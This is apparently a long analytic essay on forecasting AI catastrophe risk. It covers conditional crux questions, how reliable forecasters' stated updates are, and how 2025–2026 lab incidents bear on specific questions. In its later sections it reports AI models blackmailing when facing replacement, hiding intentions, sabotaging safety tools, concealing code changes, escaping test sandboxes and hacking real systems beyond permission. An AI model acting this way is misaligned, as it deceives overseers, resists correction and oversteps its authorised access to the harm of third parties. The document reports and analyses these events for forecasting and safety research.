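In another Manifold market, traders bet on what probability people in 2023 should have given to an AI catastrophe. A poll of experts in 2100 is supposed to settle the question. The market assumes humanity survives, so extinction can't affect the payout, but traders still have to wait until 2100 for it. The market had 17 traders and a price of 38%.

Scrooge McDuck preferred markets on a range of smaller disasters, which would work like a yield curve for deaths caused by AI (*Scrooge McDuck's Shortform*). Traders could survive to collect their winnings from these markets, which suit incident forecasting better than extinction markets do but need more traders. At one point, the price was 56% for an AI disaster that kills at least 10,000 people before 2029 and 55% for one that kills at least 1,000, even though the first can't be more likely than the second. Yudkowsky doubted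 that even these markets would capture much of the danger. He commented on Manifold's *Before 2030 AI causes death of more than 5% of humans* that in most cases where AI killed that many people, it would kill everyone.

Some incident questions are hard to settle simply because no public source will record the answer. *AI safety forecasting questions*, a list commissioned by the funder Open Philanthropy, proposes a "resolution council" to make subjective judgments in such cases. It describes Manifold as more suitable than Metaculus for loosely defined questions, since Metaculus asks for explicit criteria. A council could decide, for example, whether an AI system had been seeking power, but it would not help with questions about human extinction.

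### What a public pair can add

Forecasters on open platforms choose which questions to answer, so even on a large site a particular pair may attract few of them. The Ragnarök question about AI as the cause of a catastrophe had 433 forecasters, while the question about a power-seeking AI had 12. Those who choose to answer may also be unusually worried or unusually skeptical about AI.

A gap between the branches also doesn't show what the parent event would cause. Manifold traders put extinction at 45% if developers shut down a power-seeking AI and 13% if they don't. Shutting down a dangerous system presumably makes people safer, so the higher figure must reflect what traders would learn about AI from the need for a shutdown. Metaculus accepts such pairs, and its advice to question writers mentions cases where one factor drives both outcomes. The same announcement describes the pairs as a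 step toward measuring "the impact of particular events and policy decisions", but to measure that, forecasters would have to work out for themselves how much of the gap the parent event causes.

Pairs show disagreements that ordinary questions don't show. Two people can give the same probabilities for an incident and for extinction but hold opposite views about whether the incident makes extinction more likely. Because the questions stay open, a pair can also provide some evidence long before 2100. Once the parent question on administrative disempowerment resolves, people's forecasts on the extinction question should be close to their earlier forecasts on the branch matching the outcome, apart from the effect of other news. McCaslin and colleagues list a similar follow-up as possible further research once their questions begin to resolve in 2030. On Metaculus, the comparison would need enough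 people who had answered both the pair and the extinction question and were still forecasting when the parent resolved.

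## How reliable forecasters' stated updates are

Every crux score depends on forecasters predicting their own future opinions. They imagine that an incident has happened, perhaps years from now, and say what they would then predict for 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute's two studies of cruxes contain some evidence on how well people do this. Both reports warn that little research exists on the accuracy of conditional forecasts, and both teams often found such questions hard to answer or even understand.

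### Answers that contradict each other

In the conditional-tree study, forecasters often started with logically inconsistent answers, giving a higher probability to an event followed by extinction than to extinction of any kind. This is the conjunction fallacy, judging two things together to be more likely than one of them alone. The survey by McCaslin and colleagues checked each set of answers and asked for a revision, once per question, if they were inconsistent. The researchers later contacted anyone whose answers were still inconsistent.

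Rosenberg and colleagues checked the forecasts after collecting them and dropped 13 of the 647 sets. Six were still contradictory after the researchers had asked for revisions. The other seven implied that catastrophe was either impossible or certain if the event didn't happen, which the researchers took to be mistakes. They consider this 2% rate consistent with competent people making a few honest errors.

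That figure leaves out the contradictions that people fixed when asked, so it is less reassuring than it looks. The test is also easy to pass, since three numbers picked at random between 0% and 100% are consistent half the time. The other seven sets were not strictly contradictory. Someone who believes that AI can cause a catastrophe only after a particular event will give forecasts that imply a zero chance of catastrophe without that event, and the event may then get a very high score. Dropping these sets probably removed errors, but it also ruled out that belief in advance.

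Four of the 13 came from the question with the skeptics' highest median score, which was whether the median superforecaster from the 2022 tournament would put AI extinction at 5% or more in 2030. Forecasters could easily contradict themselves on this question. A skeptical superforecaster might expect to move to 5% along with the others if that happened, but anyone who expects this and gives the event a 5% chance must already put AI extinction at 0.25% or higher. The median skeptic was at about 0.1%.

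When forecasts contradict each other, at least one is wrong, but the contradiction doesn't show which. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026), a paper on language models, gives the example of two election forecasts, 40% and 50%, where the second outcome cannot be more likely than the first. Moving both to 45% would improve both if the right probabilities were 50% and 40%. If they were 40% and 30%, it would make the first forecast wrong when it had been right. The paper argues that correcting the forecasts well requires using the evidence and reasoning behind each one.

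The institute let forecasters decide how to fix contradictory probabilities, and their choice could change what a question seemed to show. Someone who gives catastrophe a 1% chance, an incident 10%, and catastrophe after the incident 50% has three fixes the survey would accept. They can raise the chance of catastrophe to at least 5%, which makes them much less of a skeptic. They can lower the chance of the incident to 2%, which leaves it as alarming as before but much less likely. Or they can lower the chance of catastrophe after the incident to 10%, which makes the incident less alarming.

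Long-range forecasts can be tested for consistency without waiting for the outcome. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) applies this test to language models' forecasts of stock returns several years ahead. *Probability Contracts* (2026) mentions the classical argument that for any contradictory set of forecasts, some consistent set would score better whatever happens. In the election example, moving both forecasts to 45% improves the combined Brier score under every possible result. But consistent forecasts can still be badly wrong, and people's stated reactions can be consistent with each other even if they would never react that way.

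### Quick answers and longer ones

The superforecasters in the conditional-tree study answered most of the questions twice, first in the one-minute screening and about two months later in the 20-minute survey. The table shows the correlation between their answers in the two rounds, where 1 is perfect and 0 is none.

| Correlation between the two rounds | 2030 questions | 2050–2070 questions |
|---|---|---|
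| Probability of the event | 0.37 | 0.5 |
| Estimate of extinction if it happens | 0.2 | 0.92 |
| Value of information | 0.03 | 0.99 |

For the 2030 questions, first-round scores did not predict second-round scores. Everyone gave a score of zero in the first round to a question about whether revenue from deep learning would double every two years, but that question had the second-highest average score in the second round.

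The 0.99 correlation for later dates probably reflects one forecaster's opinion of one question. The question about a million deaths and an ineffectual response scored highly in both rounds because of a single forecaster, and one extreme pair of scores can produce a high correlation by itself. For the four lowest-scoring questions in this group, the correlations were only 0.1 to 0.4.

Some of the changes have explanations other than unreliability. Forecasters may have learned something in the two months between rounds, and the institute revised a few of the questions. For example, the forecaster whose answer put administrative disempowerment in first place had earlier scored the biological weapons question at 43%. That score fell to 1.2% after the question writers completed the question's criteria.

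The adversarial collaboration also asked a few questions twice, first as ten-minute "flash" forecasts and then as ones that took about an hour. On the question about ARC Evals finding that AI models could replicate on their own and evade deactivation, the skeptics' median POM VOI rose from 0.05% in the flash version to 0.90% in the longer one, while the concerned group's fell from 1.74% to 1.35%. On another question, about two AI incidents with growing death tolls, the concerned group's median answer changed from an increase in risk to a decrease. The longer forecasts are presumably better considered, but nobody knows yet whether they are closer to how the forecasters would react if these events happened.

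Predicting someone else's reactions may be even harder. The people who stood in for the experts during screening knew the experts' views well, but their ratings of the 2030 questions had a strong negative correlation with the experts' own scores, meaning they tended to prefer questions the experts found less informative. They did moderately well on the later questions. The negative result could be partly chance, because each comparison covers only a handful of questions, each answered by four to six experts. It is still a reason to doubt anyone who claims to know which incident would persuade the other side.

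### The effect of an incident and what it reveals

The collaboration's surveys asked participants for the probability of catastrophe "conditional on this question resolving positively". Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge that this has two meanings. An *all-else-equal* forecast isolates the effect of the event itself, while an *all-things-considered* forecast also includes what the event would reveal about the world. The researchers believe most participants gave the second kind. An incident can lower the first kind of forecast and raise the second, since it may prompt useful precautions and also reveal that AI is more dangerous than people thought.

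One concerned participant's answer about economic growth was clearly of the second kind. This person would lower their estimate to about 25% if world output grew by 15% in a year. They took such growth to mean that very advanced AI existed and had not killed everyone that year, and did not think the growth itself offered protection.

The scoring formula works only for all-things-considered forecasts, because the law of total probability applies to probabilities conditional on evidence, not to causal effects. The earlier forecaster gives catastrophe a 10% chance and the incident a 20% chance, and would move to 30% on catastrophe if the incident happened and 5% if it didn't. If the same person considered only the incident's effect, they might answer 8% instead of 30%, because they expect the incident to prompt precautions. The formula would then infer a 10.5% chance of catastrophe without the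 incident, so the incident's absence, which this forecaster finds reassuring, would appear to raise the risk slightly.

### Different events behind the same "yes"

Two forecasters can agree on the wording of a question and still imagine different events. When asked what they would think if an AI resisted being shut down, a worried forecaster may picture a system defying powerful governments, while a skeptic may picture a laboratory result that meets the criteria only on a technicality. Rosenberg and colleagues point out that the two might react identically to any particular event and still appear to disagree.

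Suppose a skeptic and a worried forecaster would both keep their present estimates if a question resolved "yes" on a technicality, and triple them if it resolved "yes" because of a serious case. The skeptic thinks a "yes" has a 95% chance of being a technicality, while the worried forecaster puts the chance at 50%. The skeptic will then say that a "yes" would raise their estimate by 10%, and the worried forecaster will say that it would double theirs. Their survey answers would suggest that they disagree about what a "yes" would mean, when they actually disagree about which kind of "yes" is likely.

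Loose criteria leave more room for this. In the question about ARC Evals, "evading deactivation" means that AI models can successfully resist attempts to shut them down outside a controlled environment. After the study came out, one reader asked how much that required. A system might only need to rent computing power from several cloud providers and start a new copy whenever someone deletes one. Or it might need to break into secured private computing clusters and run across many of them, which the reader thought much harder, at least for models that need specialized hardware.

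The participants' explanations show the same split. A skeptic with the alias Blake, who gave this question a 15% chance, thought it was about whether testers could pressure a model into behavior that looked dangerous. Blake would have forecast "far, far lower" if a model had to do these things unprompted in the real world. Zoe, a concerned participant, gave one of that group's lower forecasts because copies running in the cloud would leave traces for investigators to follow, so the AI would have to find other hardware to escape, perhaps by hacking into it. A skeptic who reads the question loosely can therefore give the event a higher probability than a concerned participant who reads it strictly, even if the concerned participant expects more capable AI.

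Participants also imagined different ways a "yes" could come about. Ume, a concerned participant, would have lowered their forecast from 60% to 3%, reasoning that a dangerous system clever enough to pass the test would be unlikely to reveal its abilities, so a system that did reveal them would probably be aligned. Gus, a skeptic, would have raised his from 0.5% to 5%, because a strong result would mean that developers were building autonomous systems that were hard to control.

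Sometimes the disagreement comes from a detail of the criteria. One of the collaboration's questions was whether world output would grow by 15% in a year, not counting anything produced by AI outside human control. Stella, in the concerned group, took a "yes" to mean that people had learned to control very powerful AI, and so put the chance of catastrophe at 1% after a "yes" and 19.8% after a "no". Vincent, in the same group, took a "yes" as a sign that AI had become powerful enough to be dangerous, and put the chance at 60% after a "yes" and 13.9% after a "no". More precise criteria would help with the ARC Evals question but would not settle this disagreement, which is about what control of one AI system implies about control of the next.

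### The estimate that researchers calculated

When participants in either study rated a single question, they estimated the risk if the event happened, but not if it didn't. The researchers calculated the second estimate from the stated numbers, so any error in those numbers carries over and sometimes grows. The conditional-tree study's later survey instead asked superforecasters directly for the risk in each of 16 scenarios, including the one where none of the four events happened.

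The error grows most for events that forecasters consider likely. The median concerned participant gave an 80% chance that the US government would require testing of AI systems before deployment by 2030. Suppose someone with that view puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% and believes the requirement has no bearing on it. They should also answer 20% when asked about a future with the requirement. The table shows the effect of giving a slightly different number.

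| Stated estimate if "yes" | Calculated estimate if "no" | POM VOI |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 0% |
| 21% | 16% | 0.3% |
| 22% | 12% | 1.1% |
| 24% | 4% | 5.2% |
| 25% | 0% | 10.1% |
| 26% | −4% | impossible |

Each extra point in the first column takes four points off the second, because "yes" is four times as likely as "no". At 24%, a question the forecaster considers irrelevant scores more than twice as high as the concerned group's best 2030 question, whose median score was 2.43%. A forecaster who rounds to the nearest five points could easily say 25%, and Rosenberg and colleagues would then have dropped the answer as implausible. If an incident has a 1% chance, a one-point error changes the calculated estimate by only about a hundredth of a point.

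Asking for both estimates, as Metaculus does, would let researchers see such a slip. A forecaster who gave 24% for "yes" and 20% for "no" would imply an overall risk of 23.2%, which contradicts their overall forecast of 20%. They could then say which number they meant.

### Predicted and actual changes of mind

The adversarial collaboration provides a little evidence on whether people change their minds as they expect to. Concerned participants often said that new AI policies would hardly affect their estimates, and the median participant in that group expected no change from a testing requirement. But during the project, in April and May 2023, six of the eleven lowered their estimates, and three of those six cited the growing response to AI risk from policymakers and the public. One went from 60% to 30%, partly for this reason.

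This is weak evidence of poor self-knowledge, although Rosenberg and colleagues consider it inconsistent. The participant who halved their estimate was reacting to a broad shift in public opinion rather than to any one law. People who already give a law an 80% chance of passing have included most of its effect in their current forecast, so its passage should not change that forecast much.

Forecasts on other subjects can be tested sooner. In 2020, the funder Open Philanthropy commissioned conditional forecasts from the forecasting company Hypermind. According to *Some Thoughts on Conditional Forecasts*, forecasters predicted five US indicators for the end of 2022 and the end of 2024, first assuming that Donald Trump won the 2020 presidential election and then assuming that he didn't. The indicators were total COVID deaths, GDP, the S&P 500, employment among people of prime working age, and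 the country's rank in the World Happiness Report.

Trump lost, so only half of these forecasts could be scored. Someone could have accurately predicted the economy under Joe Biden and still misjudged how much the election mattered, which nobody can check without observing the economy that Trump would have had. Likewise, if a warning shot happens, later events may show whether forecasters correctly predicted what would follow, but not how much of it the incident caused.

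Conditional forecasts can also affect whether their condition occurs. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) analyzes such cases mathematically and separates correctness under observable conditions from correctness under unobservable ones. If forecasters warned that an incident would triple the risk of catastrophe, and developers prevented the incident in response, nobody could check whether the warning was correct.

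McCaslin and colleagues mention that the institute also ran a conditional-tree experiment on baseball games, but they report no results. Baseball would suit a test of stated updates well, since researchers can score hundreds of games in a season and see the same kind of condition both met and unmet many times. Accurate updates about baseball would not show that people can update accurately about AI, where they have no record of similar cases to learn from.

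Researchers can use any of these designs to test whether people can predict their own opinions, and they don't have to wait for a distant outcome. For example, they could ask for conditional forecasts before an election and ask the same people again the morning after it. CruxBench similarly compared prediction market prices before and after a crux resolved, but it did not ask traders beforehand how far they expected prices to move.

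Even a test like that would need many events, because people learn details of each event along with the "yes". The worried forecaster in the invented example predicted that a "yes" would double their estimate. The estimate will stay the same if the "yes" is a technicality and triple if it is a serious case. It will never double, but the prediction is correct as an average over the two cases.

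## How the questions and the forecasters have fared against events

Most of the institute's incident questions stay open until 2030 or later, but an event can resolve one as "yes" at any time. By early December 2026, published reports had probably met the criteria for the question about deceptive AI (ZD30), and events had come close to meeting the criteria for the question about the shutdown of a power-seeking system (ZA50). These assessments are based on the published wording and are not official resolutions. ZD30 is not among the questions that the institute put on Metaculus, and its broadest criterion doesn't specify who decides whether it has been met. ZA50 is on public platforms, and Manifold users were still trading on it in May 2026.

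### Deceptive behavior in the laboratories' own reports

ZD30 would most easily resolve "yes" if a top lab publicly reported deceptive behavior by one of its own state-of-the-art systems. Labs now look for such behavior and publish what they find. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 was the company's first to include a detailed alignment assessment. The Jerusalem Post describes tests from that year in which Opus 4, working inside a simulated company, resorted to blackmail and other misconduct in as many as 96% of the scenarios tested when it faced replacement or conflicting goals. In one run, it read emails suggesting that it would be shut down, then threatened to reveal a fictional executive's affair.

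Opus 4 was a state-of-the-art system, but its blackmail was not quite deception, since it threatened to reveal something it had really found. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* reports a clearer case of deception, which Anthropic described in a November 2025 paper. An experimental model hid its intentions, cooperated with malicious actors and sabotaged safety tools, although nobody had trained or instructed it to do so. The researchers had trained it on coding environments used in developing Claude, but a strict judge might not accept an experimental model as state-of-the-art.

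Further case studies on Anthropic's alignment blog are closer to ZD30's wording. They include agents altering records, hiding a code change and mislabeling a transcript. Hiding a code change is concealment, which ZD30 elsewhere expressly counts as deception. A judge could reject all of this evidence only by reading both "state-of-the-art" and "deceptive" narrowly, so the answer to ZD30 has probably been "yes" since 2025.

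None of these reports describes what the interviewee behind ZD30 had imagined, a deployed system deliberately doing something bad. Real incidents in 2026 came closer. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. All four happened during hacking exercises built by the same outside partner. Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet.

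ZD30's other two routes require an inquiry or an expert panel to find signs of deception. Anthropic held an inquiry and called the actions misaligned, but it also reported that Claude never tried to conceal evidence of what it had done and sometimes tried to stop the task. The break-ins may have caused the $10,000 of damage that the panel route requires, but Anthropic's account gives a panel little reason to find concealment.

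The false information about the simulation doesn't fully excuse the model. When Anthropic edited one transcript to make it clearer that the targets were real, Claude Mythos 5 still attacked them, even though it acknowledged a greater chance of real harm. Someone who wanted to know whether AI would knowingly do damage could reasonably learn more from this result than from the simulated blackmail, although only the blackmail counts toward a "yes" on ZD30.

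The investigation also shows that an incident can easily go unnoticed, so forecasters who are reassured by the absence of known incidents are assuming that somebody would have found one. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, found three incidents but missed a set of transcripts from exercises that also had internet access. The company found that set in August while gathering material for METR, and it contained a fourth incident, from January 2026. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found no other case as serious.

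### Power-seeking and shutdown

ZA50 requires that an AI system show at least one behavior from a list, such as hacking or circumventing its developers' restrictions, and that the developers then try to disable or destroy it. The adversarial collaboration used nearly the same question, with a minimum development cost of $10 million instead of $5 million, though frontier models cost far more than either.

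Several events in 2026 appear to meet the first part. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's models had used a previously unknown vulnerability to escape an isolated test environment and broken into the AI company Hugging Face. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, describes milder behavior. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies, and Anthropic briefed the White House.

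Anthropic says the cases in its October report had minimal real-world impact, but ZA50 sets no minimum level of harm. Running commands through a software flaw is arguably hacking, and using shortened links to evade a limit fits the item about circumventing restrictions. The second part of the question is not met, because Anthropic responded by suspending live internet access for its internal evaluations, which restricts what the model can reach but does not disable it.

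OpenAI's response to an incident in September came closer. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that an agent in a training run was supposed to search only a stored copy of the web. On September 20, it found a gap in the network filtering, reached the public internet and used a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had confirmed that the gap was fixed and tested the system further. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the pause ended on October 1.

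An agent that gets around a network restriction has circumvented an attempt to curtail its activities, so the first part is probably met here too. The second part depends on whether a temporary stop counts as an attempt to "disable" a system. The criteria don't require the stop to be permanent, so a lenient judge could decide that it counts. A stricter judge would note that OpenAI was repairing the barrier around its models and planned to keep using them. The original interview prompt was about conflicts that lead developers to shut a system down, which favors the stricter reading.

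Anthropic had also paused some training by the start of September, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Axios said both companies were slowing some work but neither was stopping.

Concern about misuse by people led to the clearest shutdown of the year, and nobody accused the models of seeking power. On June 12, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company suspended both models for every customer, as NTD's *Anthropic Abruptly Disables 2 Claude Models* reports. Anthropic understood that the government was worried about a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) describes an earlier dispute over foreign access to Mythos.

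ZA50 requires only that the shutdown come after the behavior, so if Mythos 5 had already broken into a real system by June 12, a very literal judge could count an unrelated shutdown. Forecasters who said that a "yes" would raise their estimate of extinction risk were presumably imagining developers who had lost confidence in a dangerous system. Neither an eleven-day pause nor a dispute over foreign customers is strong evidence of that.

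### Replication and larger disasters

The question about ARC Evals, now METR, is harder to satisfy on a technicality, because tests must closely simulate real conditions to count as evidence that models can replicate, acquire resources and evade deactivation.

Recent evaluations cover some of the necessary skills. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), METR reports that public models can complete some software tasks that would take a skilled person more than a day. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke into its hardest simulated company network without help, although the network had no active defenders. According to Axios, the institute also reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the live internet during one of its tests. A system that can complete day-long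 tasks and break into networks has much of what it would need to copy itself and survive, but these findings don't show that any system can do all three things the question requires.

The skeptics may learn more from this question than they expected. When Rosenberg and colleagues used the concerned group's probability of a "yes" instead of the skeptics', the skeptics' median value of information (VOI) was about 120 times as high. Neither group will know whose probability was closer to the outcome until an evaluator reaches such a conclusion or 2030 ends without one.

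The adversarial collaboration's questions about mass harm have much higher thresholds. The simplest requires AI to cause more than 10,000 deaths or $10 billion of damage within three days. For a related question about two escalating disasters, the organizers clarified which events would count. They excluded a fall in a company's market value. They also excluded AI-guided drones in the war in Ukraine, because similar violence could have happened without AI. A terrorist attack would count if AI had made a much more dangerous biological weapon possible.

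The laboratory incidents of 2026 are far below these thresholds. They also have no bearing on the administrative disempowerment question (CX30).

### Whether estimates moved as forecast

Before any of these events, the superforecasters in the conditional-tree study said that a "yes" on ZD30 would, on average, multiply their estimate of extinction risk by 3.2. The ideal test would be to ask the same eight people again now. McCaslin and colleagues suggested waiting until 2030 or later, but the longer the delay, the more other news will have influenced the answers.

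Seven of the eight gave new estimates in early 2024, and the group's average had more than tripled. Most of this increase, which resembles the predicted change, came from two people who had raised their forecasts about fourfold. If the other five kept theirs, the seven multiplied their forecasts by about 1.9 on average. The increases also came before the laboratory reports of 2025, so those reports cannot have caused them.

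During the adversarial collaboration, the median forecast also rose from 0.10% to 0.12% among skeptics and fell from 25% to 20% among concerned participants. Ten of the eleven skeptics changed their forecasts, six upward and four downward. Some of their reasons had little to do with new evidence about AI. One skeptic was correcting a typing error, another raised their forecast because most people were above them, and a third reflected that nearly 77 years is a long time. A fourth worried about a dangerous period in which AI would be gaining control over people without yet being clearly superior to them.

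Nobody could have predicted most of these changes from a crux question, because the participants were reacting to arguments, other people or their own mistakes. Anyone comparing stated and actual updates would therefore need to separate the effect of an incident from the ordinary drift in people's answers. Asking a similar group about an event that didn't happen would give some idea of that drift.

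The Forecasting Research Institute says its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) will survey AI experts, superforecasters and the public repeatedly over three years, which may make such comparisons easier. In early results, experts expected major effects on society by 2040 but disagreed widely about the speed of change. The institute had to revise its first presentation of the results because of an error in the framing of a question that involved predicting other people's views. Changes in framing can also distort comparisons between surveys.

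The institute's 2026 expert survey does not clearly show that experts have become more worried. Its median forecasts for an AI catastrophe by 2100, from 2% with slow progress to 10% with rapid progress, are below the 12% that AI experts gave in the 2022 tournament. But the two groups contained different people, and the 2026 panel was broader, so its forecasts could be lower even if every individual had become more worried.

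### The questions about other people's opinions

Two of the collaboration's most informative questions were about whether respected colleagues would change their minds. The most informative one for the skeptics asked whether the tournament's superforecasters, when surveyed again in 2030, would give a median probability of extinction from AI of at least 5%, about 13 times their tournament median of 0.38%. The small group surveyed in 2024 was well below that threshold, and even its highest individual estimate was 4.2%.

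The concerned group's best question for 2030 was whether at least three of five alignment researchers would say their probability of an existential catastrophe had halved. The five are Paul Christiano, Nate Soares, Neel Nanda, Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah. In November 2026, Forbes Australia reported that Christiano had told a Toronto audience there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years".

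This statement makes a "yes" look less likely but doesn't resolve the question. If Christiano's estimate has not halved by 2030, a "yes" will require three of the other four to report that theirs has. Christiano was also talking about a takeover, which need not be an existential catastrophe as the study defined it. One concerned participant lowered their forecast from 65% to 55% after giving more weight to futures in which AI takes control but people survive. The phrase "high risk" can't be compared numerically with an earlier estimate.

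The question can detect only a fall in the five researchers' estimates. The answer would be "no" if all five doubled their estimates, and also if none of them changed their minds. Concerned participants who trust these researchers would presumably react very differently to those two outcomes. Separate answers for a large rise, a large fall and little change would be more informative.

The two groups also trusted different people. The median skeptic expected to learn nothing from the question about alignment researchers. Rosenberg and colleagues think most participants took a colleague's change of mind as a sign of new, convincing evidence. Warnings from Christiano will therefore probably affect mainly people who already find such researchers persuasive.

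### The tournament's forecasts of AI progress

The first 38 tournament questions to resolve show that forecasters had clearly underestimated AI. The Forecasting Research Institute reports the probability that each group gave to what happened:

| AI result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
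| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The olympiad result was the largest surprise. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. The median expert had expected this in 2030, and the median superforecaster in 2035.

Experts did worse than superforecasters on green technology, though both groups expected it to advance faster than it did. Experts forecast that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters forecast $4.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with median forecasts of 0.60 million from experts and 0.32 million from superforecasters. A general tendency among experts to expect fast progress would produce both these results and their better results on AI.

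Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts working in their own fields had nearly identical scores. Both did far better than educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. Individual forecasters failed to beat the simple rules of predicting no change or extending the current trend. Taking the median of their forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but that was still not enough to show an advantage over extending the trend.

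Forecasts about AI seem to have been more accurate over short horizons. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed a set of forecasts for 2025 and found the median about right on two benchmarks, RE-Bench and FrontierMath, and fairly close on two others. On Cybench, a test of hacking skills, the median forecast was 20 percentage points too low. Based on the few dozen respondents who explained their forecasts, Epoch AI suspects that people failed to extend the existing trend and overestimated how reluctant labs would be to report high scores. Many of the following year's incidents involved hacking skills.

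### What mistakes about capabilities imply for 2100

The superforecasters were further off than the experts on AI progress, and they also gave much lower estimates of extinction risk. The tournament data give little support for inferring from their errors on AI progress that their risk estimates were too low. The correlations between short-range accuracy and views on the various long-range risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

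The experts gave the olympiad result 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did. Suppose a skeptic treats the result as a test between two complete views of AI, one that implies almost no risk and one that implies a 20% risk. If the skeptic's initial risk estimate is 0.12%, the second view starts with a weight of about 0.6%. The olympiad result would raise that weight to about 2.2% and the risk estimate to about 0.44%. If all four AI results in the table counted as independent evidence, the estimate would rise to more than 5%.

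Neither step is justified. The four results are not independent, since rapid improvement in language models explains all of them. More importantly, the ratio of 3.7 compares experts with superforecasters, not worried people with unworried ones. The most and least worried participants made similar short-range forecasts, so the result probably provides little evidence about which group is right about extinction.

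The skeptics had also said in advance that impressive capabilities would not change their minds. The median skeptic's VOI was zero for two of the collaboration's questions about AI capabilities. The first was whether AI would be responsible for solving one of several famous mathematical problems by 2030. AI helped to prove one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026, but a panel would still have to find that prompts to an AI system had identified the key pieces of the solution for the question to resolve "yes". The second was whether AI would forecast more accurately than a team of ten superforecasters. Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several models are already statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters in accuracy.

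A skeptic whose estimate hasn't moved since these results is therefore behaving as forecast. Whether that is reasonable depends on why they thought the risk was low. Some skeptics expected AI to remain poor at tasks they considered necessary for a catastrophe, and they have reason to reconsider. Others based their estimates on slow adoption, the difficulty of building capable robots, or people's ability to respond to danger, and a mathematical proof is little evidence against any of those.

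The two groups in the collaboration also gave similar odds that powerful AI, defined as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains, would arrive this century. The median skeptic gave it a 90% chance by 2100 and the median concerned participant gave it 88%. If a skeptic who puts the risk at 0.12% believes that only powerful AI could cause the catastrophe, becoming certain that it will arrive would raise that estimate to just about 0.13%.

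The date of arrival could matter much more. The median skeptic's date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, and the median concerned participant's was 2045. The skeptics also expected any serious harm to come later. They gave a 7.6% chance before 2100, and a further 12% between 2100 and 2200, to a group of bad outcomes that included extinction, the loss of half the population and a collapse in human well-being. If faster progress moved the risk from 2100–2200 to before 2100, the chance of such an outcome this century would rise to nearly 20%. A skeptic who decides that AI is progressing decades faster than they expected could therefore become much more worried about this century without changing their view of how dangerous AI will eventually be.
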